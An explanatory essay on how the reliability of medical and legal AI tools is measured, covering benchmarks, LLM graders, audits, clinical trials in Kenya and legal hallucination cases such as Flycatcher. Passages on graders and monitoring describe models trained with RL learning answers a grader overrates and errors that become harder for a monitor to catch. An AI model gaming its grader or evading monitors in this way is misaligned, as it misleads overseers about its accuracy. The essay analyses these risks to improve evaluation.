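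Ordinary preference training discards information about who preferred which answer. If 80% of raters prefer answer A and the other 20% always prefer answer B, a reward model that fits these choices scores A about 1.4 points higher. It would learn the same scores if every rater picked A 80% of the time, as people do when a choice is close. If the 20% are the patients answer A describes, their objection may be the best evidence that something is wrong with it. Developers can detect this pattern only if they record who made each judgment and compare the groups before combining their judgments.

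## Benchmarks, automatic graders and audits

Physicians, equity experts and patients disagree about which answers are biased, accurate or safe. A model's reliability score therefore depends on who or what scored it, and also on which questions the testers chose. The same chatbot can do very well on an exam and badly in an audit.

### What an exam score can show

Exams are easy to score and easy for other researchers to rerun. A high mark on MedQA shows that a model can recall medical facts and apply them to a tidy description of a patient. But the model only has to pick an option, so the mark is weak evidence about whether it would ask for missing information or invent a reference. MedQA is also public, so a newer model may have seen its questions in training.

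Open-ended cases have no answer options, but a model may not need to read much of them. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) fed medical cases to GPT-5 a little at a time and scored its answer at each stage. Fifty of the cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series of difficult diagnoses and were published after GPT-5's pretraining data ended. A typical case has about 1,080 words. With only about the first 40 words, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the cases and put it first in 12%.

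GPT-5 needed even less of the case text for questions about how to manage a patient. It reached at least 80% of the maximum score on four of five questions within the first 50 tokens. The researchers suspect that the questions revealed key details and that the rubrics reward good guesses. If a model scores nearly as well without most of the case, the test can't show that it weighed the evidence as a doctor would. Rerunning the test with the text deleted is a simple way to check for this problem.

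### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's HealthBench uses physicians' rubrics to score conversations. In April 2026, OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own work in consultations, documentation and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples come from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural share.

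Over-sampling hard cases makes a test better at separating strong models, but it lowers the scores. Suppose hard conversations make up 10% of the original collection and 35% of the benchmark, and a model scores 30 on them and 70 on the rest. Its average would be 66 on the original collection and 56 on the benchmark. A model loses points for omissions as well as for errors, so a score of 56 doesn't mean that 44% of the answers are wrong.

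The April scores below come from The Decoder's report, and the September scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its newest flagship model.

| Who answered | Score | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | April |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | April |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | April |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | April |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | April |
| Physicians | 43.7 | April |
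| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 | April |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | September |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | September |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | September |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 | September |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | September |

ChatGPT for Clinicians is a free service for verified US clinicians, with a search function that covers millions of peer-reviewed sources. On an OpenAI benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher within this service than on its own, while GPT-5.4 on its own scored only two points higher than GPT-5. The Decoder points out that some of the 11-point gain could come from how OpenAI built the benchmark, which weakens the evidence for the value of good retrieval.

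OpenAI wrote the test, ran it on its own models and used one of them, GPT-5.4, as the grader. It also ran the Claude models for the September table. The data are public, so others can repeat the work, though they may get different results. Anthropic reported 66.0 for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same parameters as Fable 5 but lacks some of its filters. Fable 5 got 60.9 in OpenAI's run. The filters may explain part of this five-point difference, and the settings or grading could explain the rest. The difference is larger than Astra's lead over Fable 5, so the table isn't good evidence about which company's model gives the best medical answers.

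Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* is an independent alternative, for which the company runs every test itself. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 58 points. The index covers much more than advice, however. Half of the weight goes to office work, the use of software tools and reasoning over long documents, while medical knowledge counts for 25% and avoiding hallucinations for 10%. A model whose score for avoiding hallucinations fell from 90 to 40 would therefore lose only five points overall, so a hospital that cares mostly about invented facts should look at that score separately.

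### Models against physicians

The physicians scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, even with unlimited time and internet access. Most of the models scored higher, but that doesn't mean the physicians would give worse care. A doctor who answers a colleague in three sentences will lose points for anything he thought too obvious to mention.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a comparison that depended less on rubrics. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and the internet but without AI. A separate panel of physicians then reviewed 3,500 replies by people and models for accuracy, completeness, communication and how much they helped with a health decision. The panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above those from the physicians and older models. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs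 and more often asked for context it needed.

This comparison is better evidence than a rubric score, because a physician can mark an answer down for a fault the rubric doesn't list. But OpenAI chose the conversations and published the results to promote the model. Reviewers may also recognize a chatbot's style, even if they aren't told who wrote each reply. And the comparison covers only written replies, whereas a doctor can examine the patient and call back the next day.

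Human experts make many mistakes in this kind of test. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared experts' and chatbots' answers to patients' questions about weight-loss operations. Reviewers marked 17.3% of the experts' answers incorrect and 9.8% potentially harmful or misleading. The figures for chatbots were 5.4% and 2.7%. A chatbot's error rate is hard to interpret without a human error rate for the same questions, although a high human error rate doesn't make a harmful answer acceptable.

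### How well automatic graders agree with physicians

Physicians are too slow and expensive to grade every answer, so most large tests use a language model as the grader. To see how well this works, Buckley and colleagues collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given in seven studies. They had eight language models score the same responses with the same published rubrics. The table shows how often two physicians agreed with each other, and how often the best of three leading models agreed with a physician.

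| Task | Two physicians | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult diagnoses from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Clinical reasoning on the journal's teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency cases from a Boston hospital | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Unpublished diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Decisions about managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

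These figures overstate how well the models grade, because a tester has to choose a grader before knowing which will do best. On the cases with the 19-point rubric, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. Their average scores were 57% and 59%, compared with 74% for both Gemini and the physicians.

These graders' errors varied by task, whereas a grader that was always 15 points too harsh would still rank models correctly. Claude was the harshest of the three on the journal's difficult diagnoses, giving an average of 71% where physicians gave 88%. On the emergency cases it was the most lenient, giving 82% where physicians gave 78%. No single correction would fix both errors, so a developer who has checked a grader on one kind of task still has to check it on the next.

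The percentage of agreement can itself mislead when most answers deserve the same score. If physicians approve 90% of answers, a grader that approves everything will agree with them 90% of the time. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the grader gave its scores at random but in the same proportions. For the grader that approves everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. A perfect grader has a kappa of 1.

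Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller grader, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task and called the result PrecepTron. Training raised its agreement with physicians from 82% to 92% on the difficult diagnoses and from 46% to 61% on the cases with the long rubric. On the emergency cases, percentage agreement also rose, but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable than training and reduced agreement on the teaching cases from 76% to 67%.

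PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading, which makes it useful for repeating old comparisons with new models. But a grader trained to match a group of physicians will also learn their blind spots. In one of the experiments with shortened cases, PrecepTron gave full marks to a borderline diagnosis, and the researchers think it may have learned this leniency from the physician whose scores it was trained on.

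### Length, and graders that resemble the reward

Automatic graders can give longer answers higher scores for two reasons. The grader may be biased toward length, as the one in FLAME seemed to be, and a rubric that mostly rewards inclusion gives longer answers more chances to earn points. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench Professional scores for length, which should reduce both effects. But the adjustment doesn't distinguish necessary warnings from padding, so it could also penalize a reply that is long for a good reason. A more direct check is to have the grader score an answer with and without a few added sentences that are true but useless, so that any increase comes from the padding.

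Buckley and colleagues tested whether GPT-5, Claude and Gemini favored their own answers when grading on four of their five tasks, and found no systematic preference. This is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's use of GPT-5.4 as a grader, though that was a different model with different tasks.

That study does not show that its graders would stay accurate during training, because the responses came from clinicians and from models that nobody had trained against those graders. RL searches for answers that a grader overrates and makes them more common. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts one kind of vague answer, which makes up 1% of a model's answers. The grader will look about 99% accurate. If training raises that share to 30%, the same grader will be wrong about roughly 30% of the answers, and a test that uses it will show an improvement.

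A developer should therefore measure the grader's agreement with physicians again after training, using the new model's answers. For its final test, Baichuan relied on a grader like the one used in training. Another company's model is a better choice, though it can share weaknesses with the training grader, such as accepting a claim just because it is on the right topic.

### Testing legal answers

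In law, a tester can check many facts against court records without an expert opinion. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Legal Fictions*, asking general chatbots about randomly chosen US federal cases, including which judge wrote the opinion and whether a later court had overruled it. The models had no documents to consult, and their hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Some questions contained a false premise, such as a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, and the models often accepted it.

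A random sample of cases includes many that lawyers seldom ask about, so those rates are probably higher than lawyers would have seen in ordinary work. In a 2025 journal article, Magesh and colleagues instead wrote roughly 200 research questions for commercial tools and judged the answers by hand.

Their results show why a hallucination rate should be reported with the share of questions a tool answered. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on about 17% of questions. But Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, while more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete. Among complete answers only, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and more than 40% for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of all questions and answered 42% accurately.

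With 200 questions, a measured failure rate of 17% means the true rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 22%. The questions were also deliberately difficult, and all the tools date from early 2024. The results refuted the vendors' claims at the time, but a law firm can't use them to determine how often today's versions fail.

Newer legal tests often score whole tasks with many criteria. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 met an average of 92.0% of the criteria in the Legal Agent Benchmark, but met all of them in only 16.9% of tasks. These figures are compatible, since a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all the criteria in a 21-criterion task about 17% of the time. For a lawyer, a missed criterion could be as minor as an omitted heading or as serious as a missed filing deadline, which can lose the case.

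### The BMJ Open audit

An audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open*, which newspapers covered in April 2026, found 49.6% of chatbots' health answers problematic. According to HealthDay (2026), the team asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five topics: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 answers, judging 30% "somewhat" problematic and 19.6% "highly" problematic.

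The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the audit was designed as a real-world test. But the researchers had picked fields full of misinformation, and Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that they wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misleading advice. This is a sensible way to find faults, and some people do ask leading questions, but it can't show how often ordinary health questions get bad answers. For example, if 5% of real questions were like these and half of their answers were problematic, compared with 4% of answers to other questions, the overall rate would be about 6%.

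The chatbots were also old by the time the audit appeared. The team collected the answers in February 2025, and PsyPost lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. The last label may be wrong, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT the previous summer. The audit didn't cover the reasoning models now available.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) suggests that training data are partly to blame for the problematic answers. Chatbots learn from forums and social media, and from only the 30% to 50% of studies that are free to read. This explanation is plausible, but the audit didn't test it, and a leading question could mislead even a model trained on every study.

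The choice of questions can greatly change the result. The reviewers in *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* marked no answer from ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4 as incorrect. That result and Tiller's can both be right, since a patient who asks what to eat after an operation isn't pushing for a false answer. An audit like Tiller's is best for finding kinds of questions that need work, while a random sample of real questions is better for estimating how often people get bad advice.

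### How many answers does it take?

A clean result from a small test leaves plenty of room for serious errors. If a model makes an error with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent answers, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.01$ and $n=300$, that is

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.049$$

A model that gives dangerous advice once in every 100 answers would pass a 300-answer test without an error about 5% of the time. After $n$ answers without an error, testers can rule out error rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For the roughly 80 answers that each chatbot probably gave in the bariatric study, that limit is nearly 4%. To rule out an error rate above one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 answers without an error.

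Even a low rate of dangerous answers matters because so many people use these systems. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. If each person asked one question and 1 in 100,000 answers were dangerous, ChatGPT would give 2,300 dangerous answers a week.

The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent and that reviewers catch every error. Thirty questions asked ten times each give 300 answers, but if the model tends to get the same questions right every time, they contain much less information. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

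$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in answers to the same question. With $m=10$ and $\rho=0.5$, the 300 answers are worth about 55, and the limit rises from 1% to more than 5%. If reviewers also miss half of the errors, it doubles again.

In a larger sample, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations from their daily work before OpenAI released it, and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate, The Decoder reports. The remaining 0.4% would be about 28 conversations, or 4,000 in every million. Doctors are good judges of whether an answer seems reasonable, but a busy doctor may not look up a plausible dose or citation, so the ratings may miss some errors.

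Automatic monitoring can cover far more answers. OpenAI runs monitors over health conversations in ChatGPT, and in June 2026 it reported that the rate of responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. With billions of messages a week, the fall can't be due to chance. But a fall of 71% could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, and the monitor can only count the errors it detects. Physicians could check a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers to estimate how many errors it misses.

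### Severity and repeatability

A single error rate gives a wrong publication year and a fatal dose the same weight. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes a study of four major chatbots that found faults much more serious than a wrong year. Some answers left out emergency precautions for a miscarriage or recommended water for infants, which can be dangerous for young babies. Another suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history.

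It is safer to report severe errors separately and set a limit for them than to give them more weight in an average, where enough good answers could still make up for a dangerous one. HealthBench partly does this with a subset called HealthBench Consensus. The Decoder describes the subset as containing only highly validated criteria, and OpenAI uses it to report error rates by type of conversation. The bariatric study also counted harmful answers separately, and they made up half of the chatbots' incorrect answers.

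Repeatability needs its own measure because two models with the same average can fail in very different ways. Suppose two models each give a dangerous answer 5% of the time. Model A has a 5% chance of failing on any question, every time someone asks it. Model B always fails on the same 5% of questions and never on the others. If testers ask each question 16 times, Model A will fail at least once on about 56% of the questions, since

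$$1-0.95^{16}\approx0.56$$

Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong when asked once. Model A's errors change from one attempt to the next, so if the questions are repeated, it will fail at least once on more than 5% of them. Model B gives the same wrong answers every time, so it will still fail on only 5%. A test that asks each question once can't tell the two apart, but they need different remedies. Asking twice and comparing the answers, as Kalai and colleagues did, would catch many of Model A's errors and none of Model B's. Model B needs better data or sources for the questions it gets wrong.

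When answers are scored rather than marked pass or fail, testers can ask each question $k$ times, take the lowest score, and average these lowest scores over all the questions. OpenAI included such a measure in HealthBench. It shows how bad an unlucky user's answer may be, which an ordinary average does not. The result depends on $k$, so two models are comparable only if testers used the same $k$ for both.

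Even this measure will usually miss the rarest failures. If a model recommends tetracycline to the pregnant woman with Lyme disease once in every 1,000 attempts, there is less than a 2% chance that it will do so in 16 attempts. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 on that question would take about 3,000 attempts, so testers can do this only for a short list of questions where a mistake could kill someone.

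## Results in clinics, in public use and in the courts

Benchmarks and audits evaluate only the model's answers. In practice, a patient or lawyer also has to describe the problem, understand the reply and decide what to do, and a more accurate model helps only if those steps go well too.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested these steps in a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

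The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios. They randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

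| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the user's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

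People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if chatbot users named one a third of the time, the control group would have done so about 47% of the time.

Some of the loss happened because users didn't give the chatbot all the necessary information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message included only part of it. Users mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

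Users also had trouble picking out the relevant conditions from the chatbots' replies. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Users' final answers named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. One user explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

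The models also made mistakes of their own. When two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. When tested alone, the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, so many users would have got the wrong advice even with perfect communication.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the users with a language model playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their success on a scenario had no relationship to how well real people did on it. Developers who train with simulated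 patients, as Baichuan did for M2, could therefore produce a model that becomes very good at questioning a simulated patient without getting better at drawing information out of a worried person.

The study has two obvious limits. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to act a part, and someone really in pain might describe it better or worse. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones have had more training in asking for missing context, and OpenAI's physicians judged GPT-5.5 Instant better at this than older models, but they were rating replies that nobody had to act on. Repeating the experiment with current models would show whether the training helps.

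### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

In clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' work. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, see most of the patients and type notes into an electronic record. AI Consult reviews each part of the record as the officer finishes it. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but doesn't have to follow it.

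AI Consult runs on GPT-4o. Penda adapted the model by putting Kenyan guidelines, details of its clinics and example alerts in the prompt, without fine-tuning it. The results therefore show what a general model can do when a clinic fits it carefully into its work, but they can't show what any particular training method contributes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

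The researchers report the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. The last two columns show the underlying error rates estimated from those two figures.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error prevented | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
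| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

These are useful gains, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where the clinician had the tool.

The tool's benefit depended largely on whether clinicians acted on its alerts. At first, clinicians who saw the alerts resolved barely more of the serious (red) ones than colleagues whose alerts were hidden, and in the first month treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with others. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors reached 13%. Penda used the same model throughout, although it was still adjusting the prompts in the first month.

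Because the physicians rated notes, some of the improvement may be in the notes alone. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with about 490 for the others. Some of those with the tool may only have been recording things they would have done anyway. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, much larger than the reduction in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had also been judging the notes during the visit. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly, much as a model in training learns to produce answers that its grader scores highly.

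### Did patients do better?

Eight days after a visit, Penda phoned patients to ask how they felt. About 60% didn't answer. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Patients' behavior after a visit can also be a misleading measure of care. Among patients whose medication a physician judged inappropriate, 7.9% went elsewhere for treatment, compared with 12.3% of those whose medication was appropriate, presumably because many in the first group had wanted the medicine. Training a model on patient satisfaction would risk rewarding unnecessary prescriptions.

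*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial designed to determine whether AI Consult affected patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

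After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The raw and adjusted results probably differ because some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. The adjusted result was not statistically significant either, and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

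Experts reviewed 2,000 visits from the trial, and the odds that they found the recorded treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high in the AI group. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports this improvement in its headline, although the trial's main outcome was treatment failure.

Better decisions may have had little effect on treatment failures because most patients in primary care recover anyway. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of these errors evidently do no visible harm within two weeks. Some harm also takes longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch signs of a heart defect in a baby she says she would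 otherwise have sent home. Such a baby might well have seemed fine at 14 days. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

The control group may also have benefited somewhat from AI Consult. In the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. Any who were then assigned to the control group could have kept that habit.

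### When clinicians overrule good advice

Human checking can block good AI advice as well as bad. In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. Since the panel rated only 42 pieces unsafe or inappropriate, at least 190 of those ignored were not. The panel considered the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice justified in only 28% of cases.

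This could explain part of the weak effect on patients. The trial offered no incentives to use the tool, whereas coaching and feedback had greatly increased its effect in the earlier study. Clinicians need to be free to refuse the tool's advice, since about 4% of it was unsafe or inappropriate. Even though they could refuse it in this trial, the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harm.

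Reviewers thought that two deaths in the earlier study might have been preventable. One was an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts were not yet appearing reliably. The other patient was in the group without the tool, where alerts about the patient's chest pain were hidden from the clinician.

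### Fewer flagged errors in ChatGPT

Trials like these are slow, so companies also monitor real conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI reported a 71% fall in flagged health responses, but the figure is hard to interpret because the company didn't give the starting rate or the monitor's accuracy.

Suppose the monitor catches a share $s$ of the responses with errors and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. If $p$ is the true share of responses with errors, the share it flags is

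$$sp+f(1-p)$$

A fall in flags from 10% of responses to 2.9% could reflect a larger or smaller fall in the true error rate. If the monitor always catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of good responses, the true rate fell by more, from about 10.3% to 1.2%. If the monitor never flags a good response but catches 80% of the old model's errors and only 40% of the new model's, the true rate fell by less, from 12.5% to 7.3%, or by 42%. The new model's errors could be harder to catch if OpenAI trained it against a similar checker, though the company doesn't say whether it did.

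Shorter answers could also lower the rate, since they contain fewer claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of being flagged, cutting an answer from 30 claims to 10 lowers its chance of at least one flag from 26% to 10%.

It is also unclear how much of the fall comes from training. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May, within the two months it describes, and credits both more capable models and its work with physicians. Better search or a change in what people asked could also have contributed. The company could isolate the effect of health training by randomly assigning users to two versions of the same model that differ only in that training. But this experiment would measure only errors in the responses, and the study by Bean and colleagues shows that much can go wrong even after the model gives a good response.

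### Counting invented citations

In law, the most quoted evidence from real use is French lawyer Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,545 in early June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The latest figure, from the legal technology company Vaquill, is 2,184 cases in October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

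The total grew twelvefold in the first of those intervals, but nobody can conclude that the tools got worse. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case when a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions where AI use was only alleged. For an invented citation to appear there, someone has to use AI for a filing, the model has to invent something, the lawyer has to miss it, an opponent or judge has to notice, and the judge has to write about it. The number of new cases is roughly

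$$\text{filings made with AI}\times\text{share with an uncaught hallucination}\times\text{share that a court reports}$$

Suppose that over a year the number of filings involving AI quadruples, each filing becomes half as likely to contain a fake citation, and courts become twice as likely to spot and report one. The number of new reported cases would quadruple even though the filings had become more reliable.

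All of these factors have probably changed. More lawyers use AI, and judges and opponents now know what to look for. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker, according to TinyApps. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Such a rule could reduce fake citations and make courts more likely to punish those that remain.

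The database also contains little information about less obvious errors. An opponent can expose an invented case in minutes because a search for it finds nothing. It takes more legal knowledge to notice that a real case has been cited for a rule that a later court overruled, and anyone who notices may take it for an ordinary human mistake. Errors in legal advice or contracts that never reach a court don't appear at all.

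### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

In one such case, a toy company, Flycatcher, sued several sellers for trademark infringement and other offenses. Steven Feldman, who represented the seller Affable Avenue, filed a brief in June 2025 asking the court to dismiss the claims. A lawyer for another defendant found that at least 13 of the cited cases did not exist and that eight real ones did not contain the words the brief quoted. That lawyer told Feldman privately, and reported the problem to the court only when Feldman failed to withdraw the brief.

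The judge ordered Feldman to explain himself. His reply compared legal writing to the work of scribes in ancient Assyria, and it attributed a quotation to an earlier ruling on fake citations when the words came from an article about that ruling. Before the hearing, he submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent case. At the hearing, the judge said that a quarter of the cases in his first brief were hallucinations. Feldman replied that it was 14 out of 60, or 23%.

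Feldman said he had put that first brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, but he had not checked the citations himself. In February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that he had acted in bad faith, and she entered a default judgment against his client. Affable Avenue therefore lost without a ruling on the merits of its defense, and the court will decide the damages later. Failla stressed that she did not object to using AI as such. She punished Feldman for repeatedly refusing to verify its output and to be honest about it.

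### What a duty to check changes

US federal courts already required lawyers to read the authorities they rely on, long before chatbots existed. The duty doesn't make a model more accurate, but it can stop many of its errors from reaching a judge. If a share $e$ of a tool's answers contain a bad citation and the lawyer catches a share $c$ of these, the share that gets through is

$$e(1-c)$$

Suppose an AI tool gives a bad citation in 20% of its answers and a lawyer catches 95% of these errors, so 1% of answers get through with a bad citation. If training lowers the error rate to 5%, but the lawyer comes to trust the tool and catches only 70% of the errors, the share rises to 1.5% and the better tool leads to more errors in court. These numbers are invented, and real ones can't be calculated from court records, which contain only the errors that lawyers missed. The example shows why a vendor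 should test both how often its tool is wrong and how carefully lawyers check its answers.

The type of check matters too. Feldman's three rounds of AI review were no substitute for reading the cases, and may have added errors, as he claimed. A second program can help if it looks up each citation in a complete database, but someone still has to decide whether a real case supports the argument.

When a lawyer doesn't check citations, the courts can still avoid a wrong ruling, but the mistake harms other people. In *Flycatcher*, the judge never relied on the invented cases, but the other parties and the court had spent a lot of time on them. A New York judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also warned of harm to the reputation of judges whose names appear on invented opinions. The client can be harmed most. After the default judgment against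 Affable Avenue, its remedy would presumably be to sue its lawyer for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

Most penalties reported so far have been milder. AFP describes another case in which a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite hallucinated citations because they were right on the merits.

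A lawyer's duty to check AI answers protects only people who have a lawyer. If a tenant ignores an eviction summons because a chatbot wrongly told her she could, she files no brief for an opponent to check. She loses because she didn't appear, and the court has no reason to mention AI in its ruling.
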